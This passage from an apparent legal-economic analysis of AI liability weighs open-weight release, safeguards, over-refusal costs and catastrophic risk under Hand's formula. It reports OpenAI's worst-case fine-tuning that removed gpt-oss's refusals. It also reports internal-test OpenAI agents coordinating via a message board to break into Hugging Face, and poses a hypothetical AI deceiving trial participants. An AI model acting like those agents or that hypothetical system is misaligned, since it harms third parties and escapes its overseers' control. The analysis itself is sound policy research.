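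Privacy is a practical reason for many users to want open weights. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, Wisconsin Law Review, 2026) cites a study in which Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 performed as well as leading closed models on complex cases from a Boston teaching hospital. A hospital may therefore be able to keep its patient records in-house without accepting a weaker model. Hosted models are becoming less private in one respect, because monitoring for misuse requires keeping data. With Fable 5, Anthropic began retaining business customers' traffic on its strongest models for 30 days.

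Open weights also help competition and local adaptation. A start-up can build on a published model without paying its developer for each use, and a university can retrain one for a language with too few speakers to interest a large company. Nobel and colleagues add that large technology companies can use openness to entrench their power, so the gain to competition is not guaranteed.

The defensive case for open weights is stronger than critics usually admit. Tiered access helps only the defenders a company approves, and a small water utility may lack the paperwork or be in an ineligible country. Approved defenders can also lose access, as they did during the June suspension, when a security team with its own copy of a model could have kept working. Anthropic itself expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need advanced tools of this kind, many more than either company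 has approved.

Open weights, however, are already causing harm. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children, and that people have retrained thousands of text models to disable their safeguards. According to Nobel and colleagues, criminals use WormGPT, a tool built on an open model, to write malware and fraudulent emails.

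Existing open-weight models reduce both the risk and the benefit that a new release adds. A developer that cites them to show that its own model adds little risk must also accept that the hospital and the university could have used them instead.

### Testing the worst case before publishing

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights should test versions altered as an attacker might alter them, as well as the version it releases. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* how they tried to make the larger of the two gpt-oss models as dangerous as possible. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

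The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals almost to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and material collected by experts, and another on hacking contests.

The biology version scored below o3, a hosted OpenAI model, on every internal test but one, where it scored one point higher. OpenAI had already rated o3 below its "High" danger level. In tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, the biology version performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than a DeepSeek model with a browser. The hacking version barely improved on the original. No model the team tried could break into the simulated computer networks without hints.

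Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights might slightly increase the biological abilities of open models but would not advance them substantially. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group agreed that the altered model did not reach the "High" level. OpenAI published the weights.

The study was careful, but it probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because the team did not retrain the rival open-weight models in the same way. That flaw counts in OpenAI's favour, but other limits matter more. The training sets were small, the tools were simple, and OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release. The study also measured what attackers could do in 2025, while the weights will remain available as attackers' methods improve. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each adding little, could together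 reach dangerous levels.

Casper and colleagues examined the documents for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models of 2025. Only those for gpt-oss reported tests of tampering, and none mentioned staged deployment. Because the gpt-oss tests show that such testing is possible, a developer sued over a later model would have difficulty arguing otherwise.

### Choices between open and closed

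A plaintiff can propose alternatives between publishing the weights and keeping everything secret. Nobel and colleagues divide an AI system into eight components: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational control and records, the applications built on the model, and the people who make it. Each can be more or less open. They argue that treating openness as all or nothing pushes legislators towards banning open models, because a ban then looks like the only way to reduce the risk.

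Considering each component of the system separately also improves the balancing, because different benefits depend on different components. People who want to hold a developer to account may need its system prompts and incident records more than its weights. The hospital needs a copy it can run itself, but has little use for the training data. If a developer can provide most of a benefit by giving access to something less dangerous than the weights, a court should count only the rest of that benefit as lost when the weights are withheld.

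A developer can also share part of a model, or share it with only some people. It can let a small group download the weights before everyone else. It can run part of the model on the user's computer and the rest on its own, though this slows the model down and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. It can tie the model to particular secure hardware, which few users have. Encryption could in principle let people run a model without being able to read its weights, but Casper and colleagues report that current methods handle only tens of millions of weights, fewer than the smallest GPT-2 has. For now, early access for a vetted group is the most realistic of these options.

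### The limits of withholding

Restricted weights can still leak. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Attackers may also be able to copy a model's abilities without its weights, by training another model on its answers. Anthropic has reported large-scale attempts to do this with its models, which is one reason it added a filter for such requests to Fable 5.

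Withholding a model also becomes less useful as other developers catch up. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards. Nobel and colleagues cite an estimate that open models trail closed ones by about three months on average. So withholding a model usually delays the risk by only months, and the benefit depends on what defenders do in that time.

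Those who have access to a restricted model gain power over those who do not. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access to its verification programme at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A bank that gets the model can repair its systems before a competitor that does not. Published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would reduce this imbalance without giving the model to everyone. Anthropic now publishes criteria and some target times, and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, though reapplying to the same company is not an independent appeal.

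A model can do harm before any customer has it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of an internal test. Axios reported in August that, according to two OpenAI employees, the agents had set up a message board to share the software flaws they found, which helped them break in. A plaintiff who proposes non-release should therefore subtract the harm the model could still do during internal use from the harm that non-release would prevent. A developer that chooses non-release still has to pay for secure computers, monitoring and limits on what the model may do inside the company.

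## Weighing widely spread benefits against a rare catastrophe

A filter or a delayed release slightly burdens a great many people, such as a chemist who waits longer for an answer or a student who gives up on a question. In return, the chance of a disaster that could kill thousands or millions falls slightly. Anyone applying Hand's formula has to express both sides in the same units, usually dollars a year, and then decide whether adding them up is the right way to choose.

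### Counting the benefits a safeguard removes

As with the mower guard, only the benefits the safeguard takes away count. A user's loss from a blocked answer is what they would have paid for it minus the value of the next best thing they can get. If a chemist would pay $20 for an answer and can find one worth $15 in a textbook or from another model, the refusal costs the chemist $5.

When a model refuses a request, people other than the user may lose too. Suppose a volunteer would pay $50 for help repairing a flaw in a free program, and the repair would save the program's users $5,000 in expected losses. The model's developer can charge the volunteer at most $50, so the $5,000 is an externalized benefit, meaning a gain to society that nobody pays the developer for. Losing it still counts as a cost of refusing. Lost wages and taxes don't count, for the reasons Green gave about cigarettes.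 A hospital's savings count once, whether the hospital keeps them or passes them on to patients.

### What consumers gain from generative AI

The best evidence of what users would lose comes from offering them money to stop. In March 2026, a team of economists asked 2,000 American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for a random sum between $1 and $500 (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026, *What is Generative AI Worth?*). Users wanted $124.50 on average, but the median user wanted only about $11. Multiplying the average by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the figure for July 2026 at $183 billion. The growth since March came from new users, as the value per user fell slightly.

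These sums are consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay. They far exceed what the companies earn from consumers, an estimated $14.2 billion worldwide in 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators captured only about 3% of the social return on major advances in the late twentieth century.

The $183 billion is the value of having AI tools at all, so a developer who presented it as the benefit at stake in a dispute over a filter would repeat the mistake about the mower. If every chatbot wrongly blocked 0.05% of requests, and those requests were worth as much as the average request, American consumers would lose about $92 million a year.

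The true loss could be larger or smaller. Frequent users and people who want technical help, such as with coding, value AI more, so a filter that blocks security questions may remove unusually valuable answers. But a blocked user can often reword the request or try another company's model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued AI, and suggest that the tools may be close substitutes for the average user. If so, customers may lose little when only one developer adds the filter.

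The survey method has its own biases. People were answering a hypothetical question, and their answers may not match what they would do. The calculation ignores any value above $500, which lowers the estimate because 12% of people refused even that amount. People also tend to demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. The amount they would accept is a sensible measure of the loss when a developer removes an ability they already use, but it probably overstates the loss from holding back a model they have never tried.

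None of these figures includes gains to businesses or third parties, and economists disagree about how large the wider gains will be. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, contrasts Daron Acemoglu, who wrote in 2024 that very large economic gains were hard to foresee, with Erik Brynjolfsson, who expects massive ones. Acemoglu was considering the tasks people then expected models to perform, and models can now do far more. A forecast of national growth is still a poor guide to the value of a blocked answer, so an expert would do better to study the kind of request the safeguard blocks and who else gains from the answers.

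### Why strict liability might make developers too cautious

Externalized benefits also bear on the choice between negligence and strict liability. A strictly liable developer pays for all the harm its model causes but receives only part of the benefit, so it may have the model refuse requests that should be answered.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a question about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Most people who ask want to avoid an accident, but a few will use the answer to hurt themselves. Suppose, using invented figures, that an answer is worth $3 on average to users and their families, causes $1 of expected harm, and earns the developer ten cents by keeping a customer happy. Answering leaves society $2 better off. Under strict liability, it leaves the developer 90 cents worse off, so the developer will train the model to refuse. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing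 if its decision to answer was reasonable, and it keeps the ten cents.

The same pressure affects which products a company offers. Some chatbot users have mental health problems, so Ramakrishnan expects strict liability to push developers to serve businesses instead of the public, even if the public would benefit as much. Ramakrishnan adds that liability has probably driven useful vaccines off the market.

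The economic theory behind this argument comes from Keith Hylton, a law professor. Hylton (2006), in *Liability Externalities and the Law*, observes that courts mostly apply negligence where an activity's external harms and benefits are roughly in balance, and strict liability where the harms far outweigh the benefits. In driving, for example, the two are roughly balanced because drivers endanger each other but also make roads safer by deterring highway robbers, who prefer empty roads. *The Domain of Torts* goes further and argues that whether a defendant was seeking a private or a public benefit determines the form of liability.

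Strict liability would not necessarily suppress useful AI just because consumers get much more from it than they pay for. Hylton makes a similar point about medicine, where most patients know that they get more than they pay for, so their demand already reflects the benefit. If strict liability added $5 a month to the cost of a chatbot, the developer could charge $5 more, and the median user, who values access at about $11, would still want it. Developers become too cautious when they cannot charge for a benefit, either because it goes to a third party or because customers pay a flat fee and one more answer brings in almost no revenue.

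The second part of Hylton's theory gives Ramakrishnan's argument less support. Hylton (2008) argues in *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability* that the choice between negligence and strict liability depends on whether people impose similar risks on each other, as well as on who gets the benefits. Drivers impose similar risks on each other, but a model that helps someone make a virus endangers millions of people who pose no comparable danger to the developer or its customers. The theory therefore supports negligence for most uses of a general-purpose model, and strict liability for the few that could cause a catastrophe.

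Legislators could draw that line by making developers strictly liable only for abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan objects that the boundary would be hard to define. Running a cyberattack without human help might count, but it is less clear whether finding flaws in complicated code would, or finding them in simple code. Someone would have to weigh each ability's risks against its uses, which courts already do in negligence cases. This objection is strong for cybersecurity, where defenders need the same skills as attackers, but weaker for making pathogens, because few people have a legitimate use for that ability.

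### Paying for the benefits instead

An older view is that whoever carries on an activity should pay for the damage it does or stop. Ramakrishnan quotes an English judgment of 1880, *Powell v. Fall*, according to which a dangerous machine that cannot earn enough to cover its damage is "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". That reasoning fails if the machine also does good that its owner cannot charge for. The economist Steven Shavell, whom Ramakrishnan also quotes, would combine strict liability with a subsidy equal to this external benefit, so that the owner pays for all the harm and is paid for all the good the machine does.

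Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that exempting AI developers from liability for harm is a crude way to reward them, because careless developers gain as much as careful ones. Weil would instead use grants, tax credits and prizes for AI development that benefits the public, and notes that Congress already spends billions of dollars this way. Weil also doubts that liability would sacrifice many benefits. If a developer can greatly reduce the risk without losing much usefulness, liability will mostly push it to do so.

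Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change decisions about particular answers. In the medicine example, a developer with a billion-dollar grant would still lose 90 cents each time its model answered the question. To correct this exactly, the government would have to pay the developer $2.90 per answer, the part of the $3 benefit that the developer does not capture. It would have to pay a different amount for every other kind of question, and no agency could run such a scheme.

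Ramakrishnan is right about everyday answers. Subsidies are more practical for large, separate decisions, such as whether to give outside scientists access to a model, because officials can judge a few of those each year. Ramakrishnan and Weil also have different victims in mind. In *Liability for AI Harms*, the host of The Cognitive Revolution describes Weil as more concerned with harm to outsiders than with how companies serve their own customers. Ramakrishnan's medical examples mostly concern customers, who get some benefit in return for the risk.

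Negligence also has drawbacks. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* emphasises that people hurt by reasonable risks bear the losses themselves, like the mower users injured despite the guard. Negligence can also make developers too cautious, as Ramakrishnan accepts, because juries make mistakes and trials are expensive even for a company that wins. Ramakrishnan proposes that judges dismiss weak claims early. That would protect useful answers, but it would also give judges more chances to end a strong case before anyone weighed the evidence, as happened to the victims of the fertilizer bombs.

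### Putting a price on a rare disaster

To compare deaths with lost convenience, economists use the value of a statistical life. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, and each would pay $100 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $10 million. This measures what people will pay to reduce small risks, not what they would accept in exchange for certain death. Green's estimate from the 1990s was $5 million. American government agencies now use figures above $10 million, but $10 million keeps the arithmetic simple.

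At that value, the filter that costs American consumers $92 million a year breaks even if it prevents about nine expected deaths a year. Righetti's estimate for AI without further safeguards was 12,000 extra deaths a year worldwide. Preventing one in 1,000 of those deaths would more than offset the filter's cost to American consumers. Even if users in other countries lost ten times as much as Americans, the filter would break even by preventing fewer than 1% of those deaths.

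This calculation leaves out injuries and economic damage, and including them would strengthen the case for the filter. It also assumes that a million deaths in one epidemic are a million times as bad as one death. They could be worse, because an epidemic can overwhelm hospitals, halt trade and bring down governments. Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from ordinary risks, such as those of dangerous jobs, so it doesn't measure losses like these.

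### When the worst outcomes dominate

An expected loss is informative when the probability of a disaster falls fast enough as its size increases. Otherwise, most of the expected loss can come from events that nobody has ever observed.

To see why, suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people, which amounts to ten expected deaths a year. Suppose there are also smaller chances of accidents that kill 10,000 people, 100,000 people and so on. The table shows how the total number of expected deaths depends on how quickly those chances fall as the accidents get larger.

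| If ten times as many deaths is... | Expected deaths a year, counting events up to 100,000 deaths | Counting events up to 1 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times less likely | 11 | 11 |
| 10 times less likely | 30 | 70 |
| 5 times less likely | 70 | 1,270 |

In the top row, an expert can ignore the largest disasters without changing the answer. In the bottom row, half of the 1,270 expected deaths come from the billion-death event, whose probability is less than one in a million. No experiment could show whether that probability is correct. Statisticians call a distribution "fat-tailed" when extreme events remain this likely.

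The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that this problem is hard to avoid for disasters without precedent, because the model of the world is itself uncertain. If researchers knew exactly how sensitive the climate was, they could calculate the chance of each outcome. Because they have to estimate the sensitivity from limited evidence, they must allow for error, which makes extreme outcomes more likely in their forecasts. New evidence reduces this effect but does not remove it. If people also become desperate to avoid further losses as they approach ruin, the expected harm can grow without limit. The result of a cost-benefit analysis then depends mainly on the worst outcome the analyst chose to include.

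Critics accept the mathematics but dispute the conclusion. An infinite expected loss requires both a fat tail and an extreme aversion to ruin. Real losses are also limited, because a disaster can kill at most everyone alive. The argument applies equally to every imaginable catastrophe, from asteroids to new diseases, and no society can spend everything it has on each of them. People can also change course as they learn. Weitzman himself later described the infinite case as empirically unbelievable.

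The chance to change course is a good answer for a hosted model, which the developer can withdraw, but a poor one for published weights. Withholding a model can also carry a fat-tailed risk, since the model might have helped scientists stop an epidemic. So Weitzman's argument does not prove that caution is always justified. It does mean that an expert who presents a single expected loss should also report how much of it comes from the largest events, and whether the recommendation would change if those events were ten times more or less likely.

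### Three ways to decide

Suppose a safeguard would cost each of 100 million users $2 a year and remove a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people. It would cost $200 million a year in total and prevent ten expected deaths a year, worth $100 million at $10 million per death. Whether the developer should add it depends on the rule for weighing lives against money.

#### Maximize the expected net benefit

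Under this rule, which is Hand's formula, the developer leaves the safeguard out. The best argument for the rule is that it saves the most lives with limited resources. A society that spends $20 million per life saved on AI filters, but refuses to spend $5 million per life saved on safer roads, lets people die whom it could have saved with the same money.

Righetti's figure of 12,000 extra deaths a year would mean an annual risk of about 1.5 in a million for each person on Earth. Someone who values their life at $10 million would pay about $15 a year to avoid that risk, while the median American user values AI tools at about $138 a year. Most users would therefore choose to keep AI and accept the risk to themselves, though they would be even better off if a cheap safeguard removed it.

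The rule's weakness is that it depends on the estimates. If the chance of the epidemic were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the safeguard would prevent $1 billion of expected harm and easily be worth adding. Experts can rarely tell these two probabilities apart.

#### Cap the probability of catastrophe

A regulator could instead set a maximum chance of catastrophe, such as 1 in 10,000 a year for any event that kills more than a million people, and let developers pursue benefits within that limit. The developer could leave out the safeguard only if the model's total risk stayed below the limit.

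A cap on the chance of catastrophe is most useful where Weitzman's problem is most severe, because the regulator has to estimate the chance of passing a million deaths but not whether the toll would be two million or 200 million. A cap also reflects that some losses are permanent. A company that takes many small gambles can expect its gains to cover its losses, but a society may never recover from a large enough disaster.

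The limit has to cover the whole industry. If ten developers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1% a year and 39% over 50 years.

Any particular cap on risk will seem arbitrary unless the regulator has considered what people would give up to meet it. A cap can forbid a model that would save far more lives than it endangers. It also gives a developer whose model is just below the limit no reason to take another cheap precaution.

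#### Refuse to trade lives for small gains

Someone who rejects both kinds of arithmetic would add the safeguard, because no user would lose more than $2 with it and each victim of the epidemic would lose everything without it. Even if 100 million users each lose $2, none of them is as badly off as a victim. By contrast, anyone who maximizes net benefit at $10 million a life would let one person die so that 11 million others could each gain $1. Many people find that conclusion unacceptable, and those who defend it have to explain why the number of small gains should matter to the person who dies.

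The objection is stronger for people who bear the risk but get no benefit. In late 2025, 44% of American adults did not use generative AI, but they would still be exposed to an epidemic.

Taken literally, the refusal to let many small benefits outweigh a few deaths would forbid almost everything, because driving, electricity and medicine all kill some people. Its defenders can narrow it in two main ways. The first is to judge each person's risk in advance, so that a 1.5-in-a-million chance of death is acceptable if that person gains enough in exchange. This comes close to maximizing net benefit, except that defenders must still justify the risk to people who gain nothing. The second is to compare only harms of similar seriousness. Ten deaths would then outweigh any amount of inconvenience, but not 15 deaths from diagnoses that the safeguard delayed. The result would therefore depend heavily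 on whether the users' $2 losses represent slower emails or missed cancers.

Maximizing net benefit is the stronger approach for ordinary injuries, because benefits and harms can be estimated tolerably well and most people are both users and potential victims. A cap is easier to defend for disasters whose size nobody can bound, but a legislature or regulator could set one much better than a jury deciding a single case. Refusing to trade lives is hard to apply as a complete rule, but it is a good reason to look closely at what the lost benefits consist of and to compensate victims even when the developer chose reasonably.

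### When the loss is more than the company can pay

These rules concern what is best for society, but a company decides partly by what it might have to pay. It cannot pay more than it has, so once damages exceed its assets, a larger disaster costs it nothing extra. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence handles this problem better than strict liability, because a careful company can escape liability altogether.

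In footnote 203 of the article, Ramakrishnan illustrates the point with a developer that has $5 billion in assets and might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. With no precautions the chance is 2%. The company can choose a basic, advanced or comprehensive safety regime. Treating the stated costs as totals gives these results, in millions of dollars:

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Cost plus expected loss to society | Cost plus expected loss to the company under strict liability |
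|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

The comprehensive regime is clearly best for society. It costs $150 million more than the advanced regime and avoids another $800 million of expected harm. But a strictly liable company can lose at most $5 billion, so a 1% chance of catastrophe gives it an expected loss of $50 million. The company therefore picks the basic regime, where its total expected cost is $60 million.

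Now suppose the company is liable only if it was negligent, and it knows a court would require the advanced regime. Adopting that regime costs $50 million and removes the liability. The basic regime would still cost $60 million, including the expected loss, so the company switches to the advanced one. This is the improvement Ramakrishnan describes.

If the court would require the comprehensive regime, the improvement disappears. Avoiding liability would cost the company $200 million, while adopting the basic regime would cost it a total of $60 million, so it would choose the basic regime, as it would under strict liability. A court that applied Hand's formula correctly would therefore get less safety from this company than a court that required less than the formula calls for.

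Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives the company a "significant rational incentive" to adopt both the advanced and the comprehensive regimes, and that the strength of this incentive depends on how closely the court's view of reasonable care follows the reductions in risk. On these figures, the claim holds for the advanced regime. It fails for the comprehensive one whatever the verdicts, because the basic regime never costs the company more than $60 million. The result for the advanced regime is also close. If the stated costs are additions to the costs of the cheaper regimes instead of totals, the advanced regime costs $60 million, and the company has no financial reason to prefer it to the basic one.

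The size of the company matters more than the example suggests. With the same costs and risks, these are the assets a company would need before it chose each regime, assuming that a negligence court required that regime:

| Regime | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced | More than $4 billion | More than $8 billion |
| Comprehensive | More than $30 billion | More than $37.5 billion |

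Negligence does better in both rows, so a weaker form of Ramakrishnan's general point still holds. A company with $5 billion happens to fall in the range where negligence secures the advanced regime and strict liability does not. Neither rule secures that regime for a company with $1 billion, and both rules secure the comprehensive regime for one with $50 billion.

Ramakrishnan also makes an argument that does not depend on these figures. Under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its executives that following the best safety practices may save the company from ruin. The lawyers cannot say this under strict liability, so executives may be less likely to listen to them. This is plausible, particularly if the company knows what a court will expect. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that voluntary standards such as the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and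 Technology can already influence negligence cases. A clear standard would help a company that could afford to meet it, but it would not make a $200 million regime attractive to a company that expected to lose only $60 million without the regime.

Weil would keep strict liability and deal with insolvency in two other ways. One is to require developers to buy more insurance the more dangerous their models are. If the company in the footnote had to insure the full $200 billion, and the insurer based its price on the expected loss, each regime would cost the company as much in total as it cost society, so the company would choose the comprehensive regime. The insurer would have to be able to inspect the company's precautions and survive a $200 billion claim. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people, Righetti's central figure, would cause $25 trillion of harm at $10 million a life, far more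 than any insurer could pay.

Weil also proposes charging developers for near misses. Suppose that an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 in harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would award each participant an extra $20 million in punitive damages, so that the developer pays for the risk while it still has the money.

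American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness and are wary of awards far above the actual harm. Here the punitive award would be 200 times the compensation. The award could also be too small. If only one in ten such deployments led to a near miss, developers would expect to pay $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion. Weil acknowledges that the method fails if a catastrophe is likely to come without a smaller accident first. In that case, the company in the footnote would adopt the comprehensive regime only if someone who could block the release required it beforehand.

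## A worked comparison of five release options

Suppose a developer has finished training a general-purpose model and must decide how to release it. The developer is invented, and the figures for its model are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic. The only harm in the example is an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, which costs $1 trillion if each death is valued at $10 million.

The developer could publish the weights after refusal training, host the same model, host it with output filters, or host it with both output filters and tiered access for certain sensitive abilities that the filters let through. It could also keep the model from everyone, including its own staff.

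| Option | Added chance of the epidemic each year (assumed) | Yearly benefit (assumed) | Expected loss a year | Benefit minus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights, refusal training | 0.10% | $12.0 billion | $1 billion | $11.0 billion |
| Hosted, refusal training | 0.04% | $11.5 billion | $400 million | $11.1 billion |
| Hosted, with output filters | 0.01% | $11.4 billion | $100 million | $11.3 billion |
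| The same, with tiered access | 0.008% | $11.35 billion | $80 million | $11.27 billion |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probabilities exclude the risk that would exist without this model. The probabilities for hosting include the chance that someone steals the weights. The benefits include gains to third parties as well as users. For open weights, the expected loss is 0.10% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year.

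### One step at a time

Each row below compares an option with the one before it.

| Change | Expected loss avoided | Benefit given up | Justified? | Cost of the epidemic at which the change breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host instead of publishing | $600 million | $500 million | Yes | $833 billion |
| Add output filters | $300 million | $100 million | Yes | $333 billion |
| Add tiered access | $20 million | $50 million | No | $2.5 trillion |
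| Release nothing | $80 million | $11.35 billion | No | $142 trillion |

Hosting lowers the yearly probability by 0.06 percentage points, and 0.06% of $1 trillion is $600 million. The last column is the forgone benefit divided by the fall in probability. For tiered access, that is $50 million divided by 0.002%, or $2.5 trillion.

Filters are therefore the last safeguard that Hand's formula requires. A plaintiff suing over the open-weight version could still propose tiered access as the alternative, because it avoids $920 million of expected loss compared with open weights, at a cost of $650 million. The same proposal fails against a developer that already hosts the model with filters.

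Evaluating safeguards one at a time can mislead if one depends on another. Suppose the epidemic would cost $700 billion. Hosting alone would avoid $420 million in expected harm at a cost of $500 million, so a developer that stopped there would publish the weights. But adding filters, which only a hosted model can have, would raise the harm avoided to $630 million and the total cost to $600 million. Giving up open weights is therefore justified if the epidemic would cost more than $667 billion, rather than the $833 billion calculated from hosting alone.

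### The total-benefit error

A developer that published the weights could correctly cite $12 billion of benefit for $1 billion of expected loss, but that twelve-to-one ratio doesn't show whether it should have hosted the model instead. Users would have kept $11.5 billion of the benefit under hosting.

Open weights would pass the total test until the epidemic cost $12 trillion, or 1.2 million deaths, but they fail the marginal test once it costs more than $667 billion, or about 67,000 deaths. Between those two figures, the release passes the total test even though a reasonable developer would not have made it.

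Plaintiffs can make the opposite mistake by crediting hosting with the whole $1 billion. The hosted model still carries $400 million of expected loss.

### Are the assumed costs plausible?

The $100 million figure for the cost of filters looks too high. If the refused requests were worth as much as the average one, the 0.05% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured would remove about $6 million of the hosted model's $11.5 billion benefit. The extra computing would add little to the cost.

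Older filters would have made this a closer decision. The filter that Sharma and colleagues tested raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which would cost about $44 million here. It also needed 23.7% more computing, which would add $237 million if running the model costs $1 billion a year. The total of $281 million is just below the $300 million of expected loss that filters avoid.

The $500 million loss assumed for hosting is much harder to check. MIT Sloan describes research by Nagle and Yue, who found that running open models costs 87% less than running closed ones. They estimated that shifting demand to open models where appropriate could save about $25 billion a year worldwide. The assumed loss is 2% of that. However, some of the $25 billion is profit that would pass from closed developers to their customers, which is no gain to society. A new open model also adds only what existing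 ones don't already offer. On the other hand, the estimate covers only spending, so it omits benefits to privacy and research. A figure of $250 million or $1 billion would be about as defensible.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American consumers gain $183 billion a year from generative AI, and the total of $12 billion is about 7% of that. That share is plausible for one popular model, though users who could switch to a rival would lose less without it. The total affects only the choice of whether to release the model at all.

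The value of a life used in this comparison is slightly low. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts it at $14.2 million. Using that figure raises the cost of the epidemic to $1.42 trillion but changes none of the decisions.

### Are the assumed probabilities plausible?

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to estimate the chance of an event very similar to the assumed one: an outbreak in 2028, caused by people accidentally or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after learning that AI had not significantly helped novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. If a later trial found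 that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median forecast would be 0.7%.

That last forecast implies that such a large effect, from all AI models together, would add about 0.4 percentage points. The 0.10% assumed for a single open-weight model is a quarter of this, which is high unless the model is among the first to help novices that much.

The forecasters also disagreed widely, with the middle half of their first answers running from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. In the invented case, the developer could publish the weights if every probability were a tenth as large, but would have to add tiered access if every probability were ten times as large.

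The assumed effect of the safeguards is easier to compare with published forecasts. Moving from open weights to hosting with filters is assumed to remove 90% of the added probability, and is justified if it removes more than 60%. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% with closed weights, protection against jailbreaks and screening of DNA orders. Against a baseline of 0.3%, those measures remove about 89% of the increase. Part of that reduction comes from DNA screening, so 90% is optimistic for a developer acting alone.

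### If rivals have already published similar models

Suppose open-weight models from other companies halve the probability gap between publishing and hosting, so that publishing this model adds 0.07% instead of 0.10%. Hosting alone then avoids $300 million in expected harm but costs $500 million, so it is no longer required. Hosting with filters avoids $600 million and costs $600 million, so Hand's formula does not require that either. In practice the balance would tip towards publishing, because criminals blocked by the filters could use the rival models instead.

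Whether rivals have this effect depends on how far ahead the developer is. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and found an average lag of four months in general capability between January and May. A developer at the frontier would therefore be publishing something criminals could not already download. A developer that was catching up could more easily justify halving the gap.

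Rival models also reduce what users lose from hosting. If existing open models already met half of the need for local copies, hosting would cost $250 million instead of $500 million. That is less than the $300 million in harm it would avoid, so the developer would have to host after all.

Some of the people who lose access are defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares release policies using a mathematical model of how long each group would take to find a substitute for a restricted model. With its illustrative figures, 61% of well-resourced attackers would have a substitute within a year, but only 50% of scattered defenders, such as volunteers who maintain free software. Publishing at once would therefore help those defenders more than it would help well-resourced attackers. It would also equip opportunists who had no other source, so Commey does not conclude that publishing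 is always better. The $500 million should include the cost of attacks that the defenders would have stopped.

### If the epidemic is larger, or tiered access works better

Tiered access becomes worthwhile once the epidemic would cause more than $2.5 trillion in harm, the equivalent of 250,000 deaths. Published estimates of the average death toll are mostly above that. The forecasters were asked about epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people, so the average would be higher. Righetti compared several sources on the size of epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people, and most implied an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowered the averages to between 400,000 and 1.1 million. At 400,000 deaths, tiered access avoids $80 million in expected harm at a cost of $50 million.

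Much larger epidemics would change the other decisions too. At Righetti's central figure of 2.5 million deaths, the open weights have an expected loss of $25 billion and fail even the total test. At 20 million deaths, Righetti's figure for COVID-19, the model with every safeguard has an expected loss of $16 billion. That exceeds its $11.35 billion benefit, so the developer should not release it.

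Tiered access might also remove more than the assumed 20% of the remaining risk. It is justified at $1 trillion if it removes more than half. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates the yearly cyber harm from a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview under different kinds of access:

| Access | Added cyber harm a year |
|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion |
| Hosted for the public | $67.9 billion |
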